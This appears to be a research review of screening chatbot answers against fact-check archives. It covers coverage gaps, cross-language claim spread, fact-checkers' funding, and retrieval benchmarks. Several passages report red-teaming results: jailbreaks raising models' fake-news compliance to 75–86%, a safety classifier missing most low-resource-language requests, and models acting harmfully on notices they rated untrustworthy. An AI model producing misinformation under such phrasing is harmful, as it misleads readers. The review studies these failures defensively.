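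The bigger problem is that the size of an archive doesn't show what share of circulating false claims it covers. Nobody knows how many false claims circulate in Thai, so an archive with 583 records could include most of the health rumours that matter in Thailand or almost none of them. Broad coverage is very unlikely with so few records, though, since one busy newsroom can produce that many fact-checks in a year or two.

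A single newsroom can determine what an archive holds in its language. *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* analysed a collection of fact-checks from the open-data project Data Commons, written by 454 organisations in 78 languages. Eight organisations had written 73% of the fact-checks, and 266 had contributed only one each. The eight include Factly and Youturn in India, Boatos in Brazil and the German news agency dpa, and none is American. The archive therefore probably has only a few articles in many of its 78 languages.

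### Borrowing debunks from other languages

If Turkish fact-checkers have not examined a claim, English or Arabic ones may have. How often this helps depends on how many claims spread between languages. Quelle and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in translation*, studied this using 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages. They turned each claim into a vector, linked pairs of claims whose vectors were very similar, and treated every chain of linked claims as versions of one claim.

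Most claims appeared only once. About 10.26% of the fact-checks, more than 27,000, covered a claim that fact-checkers had examined at least twice. Of these repeated claims, 32.26% occurred in more than one language. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that roughly 3% of the fact-checks had a counterpart in another language.

The result depends heavily on how similar two claims must be to count as a match. In a 2023 version of *Lost in translation*, which has slightly different totals, about 32% of the fact-checks had a match at a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8, but only 7% did at 0.9. The paper set the minimum at 0.875. Human coders checked the two least similar claims in each of 100 groups and found that seven pairs did not belong together, so the groups are fairly accurate. Other grouping methods give different results. MultiClaimNet, for example, has a much higher share of multilingual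 groups.

A low share of repeats could mean that most falsehoods stay in one language, or that they spread to other languages and nobody there checks them. Quelle and colleagues cannot tell these cases apart because they use fact-checks as a stand-in for the spread of claims. A Turkish screen gains little from an English archive if most falsehoods stay in one language, but much more if they spread, because the archive can cover claims that nobody has checked in Turkish.

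There is some evidence that false claims spread from one language to another. Lai, Toriumi and Yoshida (2023), in *A cross-lingual analysis on the spread of misinformation*, studied English and Japanese tweets that falsely promoted the drug ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19. Japanese users shared the English falsehoods widely, often before English-speaking users did. An English debunk would have been useful in Japan if it had existed in time. However, this is a favourable case for reusing debunks across languages, because the whole world was discussing the same subject during the pandemic.

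In the 2023 analysis, the word most typical of multilingual claims was "Pfizer", while "law" and "government" were more common in claims that stayed in one language. Words such as "school", "teacher" and "tax" were typical of claims with only one fact-check. Debunks borrowed from other languages should therefore help a screen much more with vaccines and international conspiracy theories than with pensions, school rules or tax rates, where a foreign verdict would often not apply.

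Claims found in several languages also tend to stay within one language family (80.7% did). A Spanish archive may therefore benefit from borrowing Portuguese fact-checks, while a Turkish one may benefit less from borrowing because Turkish has no close relative among the large pools. But language families can be very wide. Indo-European includes English, Polish and Hindi, so the figure does not show that a Polish screen would benefit more from Czech fact-checks than from English ones.

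Timing limits the benefit too. In the 2023 version, 56% of the linked pairs of fact-checks appeared within a week of each other and 68% within three weeks, so borrowing the earlier fact-check would usually have given a screen a head start of at most three weeks. For the remaining third, the head start would have been longer. According to the published version, fact-checkers take longer over claims that have crossed a language barrier, so the head start is probably most useful for those claims.

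Claims change over time. The average similarity between versions of a claim that were not directly linked fell from 0.80 to 0.73 when their fact-checks were a year apart. Quelle and colleagues conclude that claims change more when they cross languages, but the effect in the 2023 regression is tiny. Each additional link in the chain between the two most different versions of a claim lowered their similarity by about 0.063, and each switch of language lowered it by a further 0.0014. A claim that has passed through many versions is therefore hard to match even if it has never been translated. These figures compare fact-checkers' summaries of the claims, and the original posts may well differ more.

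### Conflicting and outdated verdicts

Where two fact-checks of the same claim exist, they may disagree. *FACTors* found 2,977 claims that more than one organisation had checked and summarises three earlier comparisons of verdicts:

- PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker overlapped on 77 fact-checks between 2013 and 2016 and agreed on 49 of them (64%).
- Snopes and PolitiFact shared 749 claims and gave different ratings to 228 (30%).
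- Five Brazilian organisations had 142 overlapping fact-checks from the 2022 presidential election and agreed on 97 (68%).

Most of the disagreement between Snopes and PolitiFact, a rate of about a third, seems to come from their rating scales. When researchers allowed for differences between the two scales, only one of the 228 disagreements remained. Conflicting verdicts will therefore be rare for a screen that only checks whether a claim is broadly false, but common for one that blocks claims rated "false" and only labels those rated "mostly false". The second screen's action may depend on which article the search ranks first.

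Some verdicts do not fit any scale. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of fact-checkers' needs, notes that Full Fact and the Italian site Pagella Politica publish verdicts of one or more sentences. A Polish fact-checker told the researchers that readers should remember the explanation rather than a label. Such verdicts are harder to use in screening. When Quelle and colleagues sorted verdicts into true, mostly true, mostly false and false, they could not place the verdicts of 30% of the fact-checks. A language model could read and classify those verdicts, but this would add another step that can go wrong.

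Outdated verdicts are harder to count, because the archived record looks the same after the facts have changed. The articles in *FACTors* go back to 1995, and Google's guide to ClaimReview lists no field for how long a verdict holds. Some publishers have also closed and can no longer correct their old articles.

### Fewer fact-checkers and less money

Duke Reporters' Lab counted 464 active fact-checking projects at the end of 2024, 441 a year later and 437 in June 2026. In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing, the first year in the Lab's records in which closures outnumbered openings three to one. The remaining projects work in 116 countries and 70 languages, and still number more than twice as many as in 2016. The number of fact-check articles also fell by about 6%, according to *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025).

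Fact-checkers' funding is less secure than the number of projects suggests. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a February 2026 survey answered by 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of those that described their finances, 67% called themselves vulnerable and another 9% said they were in crisis. In 2025, 38% cut full-time staff, while 23% added some.

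Much of the money comes from Meta, which pays fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms. Meta ended the programme in the United States in January 2025 but has continued it elsewhere. It provided an average of 34.3% of the organisations' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. About a fifth of the participants who reported their dependence on Meta got more than three quarters of their income from it. The Irish-based Logically Facts closed in 2025 after losing its revenue from Meta and TikTok. If Meta withdrew from other countries too, archives in languages with only one or two fact-checkers could stop growing.

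The American withdrawal also affects research on claim retrieval, because datasets such as MultiClaim rely partly on the programme's warnings, and it no longer produces new ones on posts in the United States.

Organisations are also covering fewer subjects. In the Network's survey, the share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56% in a year, historical claims from 60% to 40%, and public health from 96% to 86%. The share that worked mostly on political content rose from 11% to 19%. The survey counts organisations rather than articles, so the number of health fact-checks may have fallen by more or less than this. The trend is bad for screening chatbots, since people ask them about medicine and history at least as readily as about political speeches.

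The share of the fact-checking organisations that publish in more than one language rose from 53% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Publishing in more languages makes existing verdicts easier to find, but it adds to coverage only if the organisations also check claims that circulate in those languages, rather than just translating their articles.

### ClaimReview after Google's change

In June 2025 Google decided to stop showing ClaimReview verdicts in search results, but this did not remove the archive. The ClaimReview format is open and still works outside Search, so the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) overstated the change when it wrote that Google was ending the ClaimReview programme. Google said that the display was not commonly used and no longer added much for users. According to Poynter, a spokesperson told the International Fact-Checking Network that tests had shown no effect on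 traffic to the fact-checkers' pages.

The change gives publishers less reason to tag their articles, since they did so partly to make their verdicts visible in Search. In September 2025, Google also removed ClaimReview from its Rich Result Test, which let publishers check that their tags were correct. If fewer organisations tag their articles, or more of them make mistakes, the collection that Google's tools search will slowly become less complete, even if fact-checkers publish as much as before.

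Some publishers, including Full Fact, still tag their articles. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet* describes what can happen when software works without the tags. In a small survey of its recent fact-checks, 10% to 15% of Google searches displayed text suggesting that Full Fact had reached the opposite conclusion. A screen that takes verdicts from article text instead of the markup risks reversing them in the same way. Bill Adair, who founded the Duke Reporters' Lab's census, urges fact-checkers to keep tagging in the hope that AI search tools will use the data.

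AI companies may need permission to use these archives. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 36% of organisations allowed open distribution of their content, 25% required permission or payment, and 31% had no formal policy. About 15% blocked the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages. Only 2.9% had signed an agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% the year before. A company that wanted to screen its chatbot's answers against the widest possible archive would have to negotiate with many small newsrooms, most of which are short of money and might welcome a deal.

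## What language models write when they produce misinformation

A fact-check archive can hold a match for a myth that a language model repeats or rewrites, but it will rarely hold one for a true article the model distorts or a claim it makes up. Coverage figures for human rumours therefore apply to only some of a chatbot's false statements, and no known study measures how many. One known study has searched an archive with model-written text in several languages. It caught more than nine in ten of the false items, but its archive held a match for every one.

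### Four sources of false statements

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, sort the misuse of language models mainly by technique, such as generating false text, tailoring it to an audience or rewording it to get past detectors. For a screen, the origin of the false claim matters more, because it largely determines whether a fact-check can exist. The examples here are invented:

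| Source | Example | Could an archive hold a match? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a known myth | Asked about gout, a chatbot recommends onion water. | Yes, if fact-checkers have covered the myth |
| Rewriting a known myth on request | A user has the chatbot write a leaflet promoting onion water for gout. | Yes, if the leaflet keeps the debunked claim |
| Distorting a true article | A report that a town's tap water passed its tests becomes a report that it failed. | Rarely, because the false version is new |
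| Inventing a claim, by error or on request | The chatbot cites a court ruling that does not exist. | Almost never, until the claim spreads and somebody checks it |

One text can combine several of these. The leaflet might promote onion water as a cure and cite an invented clinical trial. An archive might contain the claim about the cure but not the one about the trial, which would be enough to flag the leaflet but not to correct all of it.

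Tailoring a text to an audience changes its style more than its claim. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) covers texts for and against disinformation narratives in ten Central European languages. In all ten languages, adapting the texts to a particular social media platform significantly changed how easily detectors recognised them as machine-written. Claim retrieval does not depend on signs of machine writing, so these changes should affect it less, but the study did not test this.

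Research on repeated myths is mostly about English. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of seven chatbot models on nine conspiracy theories, mostly concerns American politics and recommends multilingual work. Multilingual evidence is better for myths that models rewrite on request.

### Known myths rewritten in eight languages

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, collected claims that fact-checkers had found false in eight regions, including the United States, Nigeria, Nepal and the Arab countries. They turned the claims into 440 requests for news articles, translated each request into eight languages and sent them all to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Native speakers recorded whether each model wrote the article or refused.

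Llama and GPT-4o usually wrote the misinformation they were asked for, but how often they did so depended heavily on the language of the request. For claims about Nigeria, Llama complied with 69% of the requests in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali. For claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o complied with 77% in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. Both models complied least often when the claims were about the United States. These models are old, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, the differences between languages show that testing only in English can badly underestimate how often a model complies.

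An archive that included the regional fact-checkers would cover every claim in this experiment, but a screen would still have to match claims across languages. For example, it might have to find a fact-check in French for an Urdu article about a rumour from Cameroon.

In a second experiment, the team replaced the country, city or person in each claim with others from 195 countries, which probably removed most of that coverage. One original claim was that an HPV vaccine developed in Nigeria causes infertility. A general review of HPV vaccine safety would still apply to a version about another country, but many fact-checks would not, because their evidence concerns one person or place. Khan and colleagues checked 50 of the altered claims and found two that could be read as true.

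Llama also complied more often with requests for misinformation about countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. In English, it complied with 65.6% of requests about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. Many of the countries with high compliance rates probably also have few fact-checkers, so the archive of debunked claims would tend to have gaps for the same countries where the model refuses less often.

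The team tried two ways to block such requests. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, flagged 42.6% of the English requests but only 9.1% of those in Igbo. The other method searched the web for reliable sources and let the model write only if those sources supported the claim. This reduced misinformation by up to 53%, but the model also wrote far fewer articles about true claims, because the search often found no clear confirmation.

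An archive screen errs the other way, because gaps in the archive make it miss false statements instead of blocking true ones.

### A direct test of retrieval on generated text

In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) built a detector for a browser plugin and tested it on text written by a language model. Their archive held 5,000 English headlines about claims that Snopes or PolitiFact had rated false or, less often, unproven or unfounded. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned each headline into a multiple-choice question, a short passage translated into five languages, and an English text of about 500 words. It did the same with 2,000 headlines outside the archive that the fact-checkers had rated true or mostly true.

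For each text, an embedding model retrieved the single closest headline. Llama 3.1 8B then compared the two, and the system flagged the text if Llama classified them as a match. The table shows the results for two of the three embedding models. Each cell gives the share of false items flagged, then the share of true items flagged.

| Form of the text | text-embedding-3-large | multilingual-e5-large |
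|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question, English | 97.4% / 10.2% | 97.2% / 6.7% |
| 500-word text, English | 99.3% / 4.9% | 99.4% / 21.4% |
| Short passage, French | 97.7% / 12.8% | 97.2% / 7.4% |
| Short passage, Spanish | 97.9% / 9.1% | 97.3% / 7.3% |
| Short passage, Arabic | 97.3% / 11.4% | 96.0% / 9.9% |
| Short passage, Hindi | 95.2% / 12.6% | 96.9% / 12.7% |
| Short passage, Chinese | 96.4% / 6.5% | 93.5% / 4.5% |

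The lowest detection rate for any of the three embedding models was 91.6%, in Chinese. These results are very good for an English archive and a small judge. They show that a system can find the English debunk from model-written text in another language, at least in five of the world's most widely used languages.

Several features of the test make the detection rates higher than a working screen could achieve. GPT-4o mini wrote every false text from a headline in the archive, so coverage was 100%. It could also reuse the headline's wording, as GPT-4o could in the rewording experiments of Magomere and colleagues. Finally, a false text counted as caught whenever the judge answered yes, even if the retrieved headline was not the one used to write it. This looser scoring may partly explain why the rates are so much higher than on MultiClaim, where only the expected fact-check counted and a similar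 embedding model's first result was correct 38.8% of the time.

The test also doesn't check whether a text supports the claim it discusses. GPT-4o mini had to discuss each headline, so some of its texts may question or reject the claim. The test counted flagging such a text as a success, although a screen should let it through.

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. OpenAI's embedding model had its lowest false-alarm rate, 4.9%, on the long texts. Even at that rate, only about 17% of flags would be correct if one text in 100 repeated a debunked claim. Ordinary chatbot answers should cause fewer false alarms, because the true items in the test concerned the same kinds of people and events as the false ones. But the measured rates may be realistic for news and politics, where a screen would be needed most.

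Aldahoul and Zaki also tried to speed up the search by having a language model guess the topic of each text and then searching only headlines on that topic. This at least doubled the typical search speed, but the model missed the right topic for about 10% of the translated passages and 22% of the multiple-choice questions. In those cases the search can't find the right headline, however good the embedding model is.

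### Finding one debunked claim in a long text

The 500-word texts were easy to catch because each dealt with a single headline throughout. A chatbot's answer of the same length may contain one debunked claim among thirty accurate sentences.

*Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (Shaar, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to treat this as a separate research task. Given a document and an archive of fact-checked claims, a system must rank the document's sentences so that those the archive can verify come first. Earlier work started from a sentence already known to have a match in the archive.

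The team used seven transcripts of political speeches and interviews from 2017 and 2018, containing 5,054 sentences, and the PolitiFact archive of more than 16,600 claims. Comparing every sentence with every claim would have meant 84 million pairs, so annotators first removed sentences with nothing worth checking, which left 700. BM25 then retrieved 15 claims for each of these, and three annotators judged the plausible pairs.

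The archive settled only 125 of the 5,054 sentences, or about one in 40. The share ranged from 1.2% in a speech at the North Korea summit to 6.9% in a rally speech. PolitiFact concentrates on what politicians say, so the share would probably be much lower for most chatbot answers. Another 103 sentences agreed or disagreed with an archived claim that didn't settle them. For example, a fact-check of almost the same statement settled a sentence about removing members of the gang MS-13 "by the thousands". Another fact-check, about immigration officers freeing towns from the gang, supported the same general story but didn't establish how many members were removed.

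The best system reached a mean average precision of 0.522 for ranking the sentences. It combined 19 measures of similarity and ignored archived claims rated half true, since these almost never established whether a sentence was true or false. When the team gave credit only if the right fact-check was also among the first three results, the best score was 0.468.

The BM25 results most clearly suggest that the hard part of the task was picking out the sentences that had a matching fact-check. When a sentence was known to have a match, searching the full fact-check articles with BM25 ranked the matching claims very well, with a score of 0.892. The same method scored only 0.155 at picking out the sentences that had a match. The first score may be inflated because annotators saw only the candidates that BM25 had retrieved, but the gap is far too large for this to be the full explanation. An embedding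 method did better at picking out sentences, scoring 0.303, though Shaar and colleagues noticed that it often gave high similarity scores to sentences with no relevant fact-check.

Splitting a text into sentences also causes problems because many sentences make no sense alone. Shaar, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims*, examined 695 matched pairs from political debates and speeches. In 42% of them, the sentence was complete and the fact-check addressed it directly. In another 30%, the sentence was complete but the fact-check addressed it only indirectly. In the remaining 28%, the sentence had to be read with other parts of the transcript. In one example, a speaker accuses Hillary Clinton of lying about having called "it" the gold standard, and only an earlier sentence shows that "it" is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.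 Adding such context raised the matching system's mean average precision by more than ten points.

Later systems use language models to rewrite sentences so they can stand alone. *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) describes a system that picks the central sentences of a document and adds the missing context to each, which also improved the search for evidence. Choosing only central sentences saves work for a fact-checker, but in a screen it could discard the one false detail in an otherwise accurate answer.

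The system in *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025), which is designed for machine-generated text, uses a language model to break every sentence into its smallest separate claims and rewrite them as web searches. It then reports the share of the retrieved evidence that supports each claim. The system searches only the web, though the same claims could easily be sent to a fact-check archive. Web search can cover claims that no fact-checker has examined, but the verdict then depends on software.

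Tools that search archives still handle length crudely. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes part of a browser plugin with more than 140,000 users. One of its archive searches uses only the first 100 characters of a text, as a stand-in for a headline, to avoid loosely related matches. A second search uses more of the text. The shorter search works for news articles that open with their main claim, but the first 100 characters of a chatbot's answer may contain little more than a polite introduction.

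### Distorted and invented articles

When a model distorts a true article, the false claim is usually too new and too minor to have a fact-check. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) tested requests to distort real news from 34 regions in 22 languages. One request was to rewrite a true article about Leinster, an Irish rugby team, to show the team as close to collapse. No fact-checker would have debunked that story before the model wrote it.

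The benchmark has about 300,000 instructions, and the team tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. When openly asked for fake news, the models complied in 10% to 20% of cases. With jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, they complied in 75% to 86%. The detailed results show the strongest defences for American news and English-speaking regions, although the paper's abstract states the reverse. Translating other countries' articles and instructions into English did not make the output significantly less harmful. The regions are mostly wealthy and stable because the team left out countries with laws against fake news or a high risk of conflict.

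*VEX-Bench* (September 2026) covers both distortion and invention with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its two tasks are rewriting a factual article into a misleading one and fabricating an article about a given topic. Combining seven models, seven generation methods, 60 topics and two tasks gives 5,880 articles, counting refusals and unusable outputs. The topics come from news between January 2025 and March 2026 and cover six areas, including health, finance and public safety.

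The benchmark measures how much work an article would create for a newsroom. GPT-5.2 scored each article on five qualities, after the team adjusted its instructions to make its scores agree with those of two human annotators. A separate agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web to check whether the claims were supported and whether the people and organisations named were real. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the seven generation methods, on a scale from 0 to 100.

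| Measure | Fabricated | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability: specific claims that evidence could refute | 78–99 | 80–97 |
| Harm if readers believed it | 44–60 | 48–58 |
| Signs of a credible source | 51–81 | 57–91 |
| Resemblance to real journalism | 51–73 | 48–80 |
| Effort needed to verify it | 48–79 | 39–68 |
| Claims supported by evidence | 10–53 | 25–83 |
| Named entities that are real | 23–48 | 21–72 |

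The high checkability scores are encouraging for the extraction step, because the articles contain definite claims that a system could isolate. We don't know whether any of those claims already has a published fact-check, because the agent searched the web rather than an archive of fact-checks, and the team did not count how many articles repeated an existing rumour.

With the rewriting method that changed articles least, 83% of the claims in the rewritten articles still had support, compared with about 96% in the originals. An archive of debunked claims is the wrong tool for finding such small changes. Comparing the text with the original report would work better, if a system could find that report.

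The fabricated articles tend to combine real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with invented experts and contact persons. A real institution's name could mislead a claim search by bringing up fact-checks about the institution that are unrelated to the invented story. Each model reuses some of its invented names, which could help identify the model that wrote a text.

On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents for a model to write and 17.86 cents for the agent to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly because writing cost 4.34 cents with Gemini and 0.13 cents with Grok. Checking always cost between 15 and 22 cents. At the average price, a service that gives a million answers a day would pay about $179,000 a day to check them all.

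Looking up an embedding in an archive and asking a small model to judge the result should cost much less than a full check, since web searches made up about two thirds of the checking bill. The savings apply only to claims the archive covers, so a newly invented claim still needs the expensive check.

### Whether models can tell without an archive

If models could recognise false text by themselves, gaps in the archive would matter less. Kaneko and colleagues had models classify articles as fake or factual, using fakes the models had written and the true originals. The best model, GPT-5, reached an F1 score of 68.2 out of 100, and the weakest, Llama 3 8B, reached 56.3, where guessing would give about 50. A simple classifier that used the open models' internal activations did better, scoring 66.0 to 82.6. The activations evidently contain some information about which articles are fake that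 the models' answers don't reflect.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, an October 2026 study, compared how models rate archived false claims and newly generated text. The models gave each item a credibility rating from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher they rated genuine information than the archived or generated items:

| Model | Archived false claims | Generated narratives |
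|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.18 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.09 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS 20B | not tested | 0.62 |

The generated narratives were mostly not false. Two annotators audited 150 of them and classified 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable and 8 as misleading. They found none that was verifiably false. A model is not mistaken when it rates a true narrative as credible, so these ratings do not show that models recognise old falsehoods but fall for new ones.

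Kanaan and colleagues also caution that the two sets differ in format, source and how easily anyone can verify them, so the comparison cannot show that generated text is harder to judge because a model wrote it. The archived claims were 490 fact-checked statements compared with 466 credible news items, while the narratives were compared with restated guidance from public agencies. Removing quotations, speaker labels and the names of American politicians from the archived claims hardly changed the gap, which makes it less likely that the models were just reacting to familiar names.

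The audited text was mostly true, even though the pipeline was meant to produce misleading narratives and another model had selected those that seemed credible and worth sharing, accepting 8,201 of 10,794 candidates. If researchers labelled all such text as misinformation, a screen that correctly ignored it would seem to miss nearly everything. A sound test needs people to confirm that each generated claim is false before anyone searches for its fact-check.

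Even a correct credibility rating may not stop a model from acting on false information. In another part of the study, five models rated the credibility of invented notices, such as false payment demands, and were then asked to act on them using simulated tools. Depending on the model, they took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases where they had rated the notice untrustworthy. A general warning about misinformation reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but its completion of legitimate requests also fell, from 89% to 48%.

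## Giving fact-checks to language models and to screening tools

Language models judge political claims far more accurately when they are given what fact-checkers have written about those claims. In one large test, summaries of PolitiFact articles raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 0.26 to 0.90, though every claim tested had a fact-check in the archive. Several organisations already search such archives for journalists, WhatsApp users or chatbots, but they have published very little about how often their matches are right.

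### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's archive

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could predict PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact has six verdicts, from True down to Pants on Fire, its label for ridiculous falsehoods. The models could also answer "Not enough information".

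The team compared four conditions. Standard models answered from memory, reasoning models worked through the problem first, and search models could use the web. In the fourth condition, the models also received summaries from an archive of fact-checks. GPT-3.5 had condensed 24,451 PolitiFact articles into a paragraph each, and the team attached the verdict to each summary. Two people compared 100 summaries with the original articles. One found no errors, and the other found minor errors in three. For each claim, a small embedding model retrieved the three, six or nine closest summaries, and the number retrieved made little difference to most models.

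The table shows macro F1, here the plain average of the F1 scores for the six verdicts.

| Model | Without the archive | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
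| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |

When answering from memory, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32, partly because they had to rate claims on a six-step scale. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 correctly classified nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false. Reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average.

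The archive raised macro F1 by 233% on average. This relative increase is so large mainly because the models started from such low scores. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers, describes it as a gain in accuracy rather than macro F1.

The effect of web search varied greatly between models, though DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains as moderate. Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score and slightly lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's, probably because GPT-4o often found the fact-check. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, while Gemini included a link in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers. For GPT-4o, web search was therefore partly another way of reaching the same archive. GPT-4o mini did worse with both web search and the archive than with the archive alone, so extra search results may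 sometimes distract a model from the right fact-check.

The GPT models cited PolitiFact most. FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also among the top ten sources. Nearly 99% of the cited sources rated by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted as credible. Even with PolitiFact excluded, the sources leaned left on a scale based on which Twitter users shared links to each site. That scale measures a site's audience rather than its content, but users who distrust those sites may also distrust a chatbot that relies on them.

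### Why these scores are close to an upper bound

Each tested claim had its own fact-check in the archive, so coverage was 100%. The search was also unusually easy. The query was PolitiFact's own wording of the claim with the speaker's name, and the target was a summary of the article about that claim, both in English. The right summary was among the first three results for 96% of the claims and among the first six for 98%. On MultiClaim, where the queries are real posts, Multilingual E5 had the expected fact-check in its first three results only 63% of the time.

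Each summary included the verdict, so a model mostly had to pick the right summary and copy the label. Llama 3.2 3B often failed even at this, which suggests that very small models would be unreliable judges in a screen. The errors of the best system, GPT-4o with both web search and the archive, would matter less. It recognised only 64% of the Pants on Fire claims, but it probably labelled most of the others False, and a screen would normally treat the two verdicts alike.

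Researchers in automated fact-checking often exclude earlier fact-checks from the evidence. *Attacks by Content* (2025), a paper on the security of AI agents, explains that the field sees using them as "cheating", because they may not exist when a claim first appears. It still suggests that agents consult an archive of fact-checks before trusting what they read online, since misleading claims often return. This is sensible, but DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and their scores apply only to claims that somebody has already checked.

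The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and no known study has repeated the test with newer ones. Current models are probably better at searching the web, so a separate archive would help less with fact-checks that are freely available online.

### When the search finds nothing useful

DeVerna and colleagues instructed the models to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, and counted this answer as correct only when the claim's own article was missing from the results. All the models did poorly by that standard. They declined to give a verdict on roughly 10% of claims, although the article was missing for only about 3%, so most of these refusals must have been unnecessary. When the article was missing, they often gave a verdict anyway.

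This standard is somewhat harsh, because a different fact-check may have settled the claim, or the model may have been able to answer without one. Failed searches also affected the models' answers to some extent. The search missed the right article more often for Pants on Fire claims, and the models answered "Not enough information" nearly twice as often for these claims.

The weakness would matter much more in a chatbot. The situation that arose for 3% of these claims would be normal there, and each unwarranted verdict could become a false alarm.

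Khan and colleagues placed a web check in front of Llama 3.3 70B. The check tended to treat a claim as false when the search found no clear confirmation. Searching in the language of the region concerned often gave the best results, though accuracy in Igbo stayed low.

A screening tool that searches an archive of fact-checks should treat "nothing found" as a separate result and either leave the model's answer unchanged or send the claim to a web search.

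### Before or after the answer

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of ways to reduce false output, distinguishes systems that retrieve outside information before, during and after the writing of an answer. Searching an archive beforehand means looking for fact-checks that match the user's question and giving them to the model as context. Searching afterwards means screening what the model wrote. The two methods fail in different situations:

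| Situation | Fact-checks supplied before the answer | Answer screened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks whether onion water cures gout | The question leads to the fact-check, and the model can explain it | The screen has to distinguish a rebuttal from a repetition |
| A user asks what helps against gout, and the model recommends onion water | The search may miss the fact-check, because the question does not mention onions | The screen can search for the claim the model made |
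| A user orders a leaflet promoting onion water | The search finds the fact-check, but the model may write the leaflet anyway | The screen can catch the leaflet |
| No fact-check exists | The model relies on its memory or other sources | The screen lets the claim through |

DeVerna and colleagues' results apply best to users who ask about a specific claim. Aldahoul and Zaki's test on model-written text was closer to screening the leaflet. No known study covers the case where a model brings up a myth the question did not mention, and none compares the two methods on the same archive and questions.

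Giving a model fact-checks before it answers usually takes one search per question, while screening an answer with ten claims takes ten. Errors also tend to do less damage with this method, because a capable model can ignore an irrelevant fact-check, whereas a wrong flag from a screening tool may block a good answer. Screening also delays the answer if the system checks the text before showing it to the user.

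A system could combine the methods by searching with the user's question first and then screening the finished answer. If the screening finds a match, the system could return the answer to the model with the fact-check and ask for a correction, instead of blocking the answer. A false alarm would then usually add a few seconds and an extra call to the model. But the model might change a correct sentence to fit a fact-check that does not apply.

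### The Database of Known Fakes and the browser assistant

The Database of Known Fakes is an archive for journalists and researchers, built by the software company Ontotext in an EU-funded project. It held about 190,500 claims in August 2025, according to *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025). It covers most of the organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network has approved and almost 80% of the EU's 24 official languages. Contributions vary widely, from 22% of the claims by the news agency AFP to just three claims by the Belgian broadcaster VRT.

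Some of the claims come through Google's fact-check search, which returns the claim and the publisher but not the review or its evidence. A judge would have to fetch the publisher's article to decide whether the verdict on one of these claims also covers an altered version of it.

Users can have their search terms translated and choose which translations to include. Tagarev's (2025) presentation *Database of Known Fakes* lists eight languages for this search. Greek is not one of them, so a translated English query would probably miss most of the more than 3,000 claims from the Greek site Ellinika Hoaxes.

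The database also has a chatbot that answers questions about its contents. In slides from June 2025, Tagarev promised that the underlying data ensures a trustworthy response. Three months later, Teyssou and colleagues reported that the chatbot was not always consistent, partly because of the nature of language models, so access to the database was evidently not enough to make it reliable.

The browser assistant of Milner and colleagues searches the database with the first 100 characters of a web page's text and shows matches that score above 40, with a link to each debunk. The score ranks the results and is not a percentage, and Milner and colleagues do not report how many matches above 40 are correct. A second, semantic search compares a larger part of the text with other fact-check collections.

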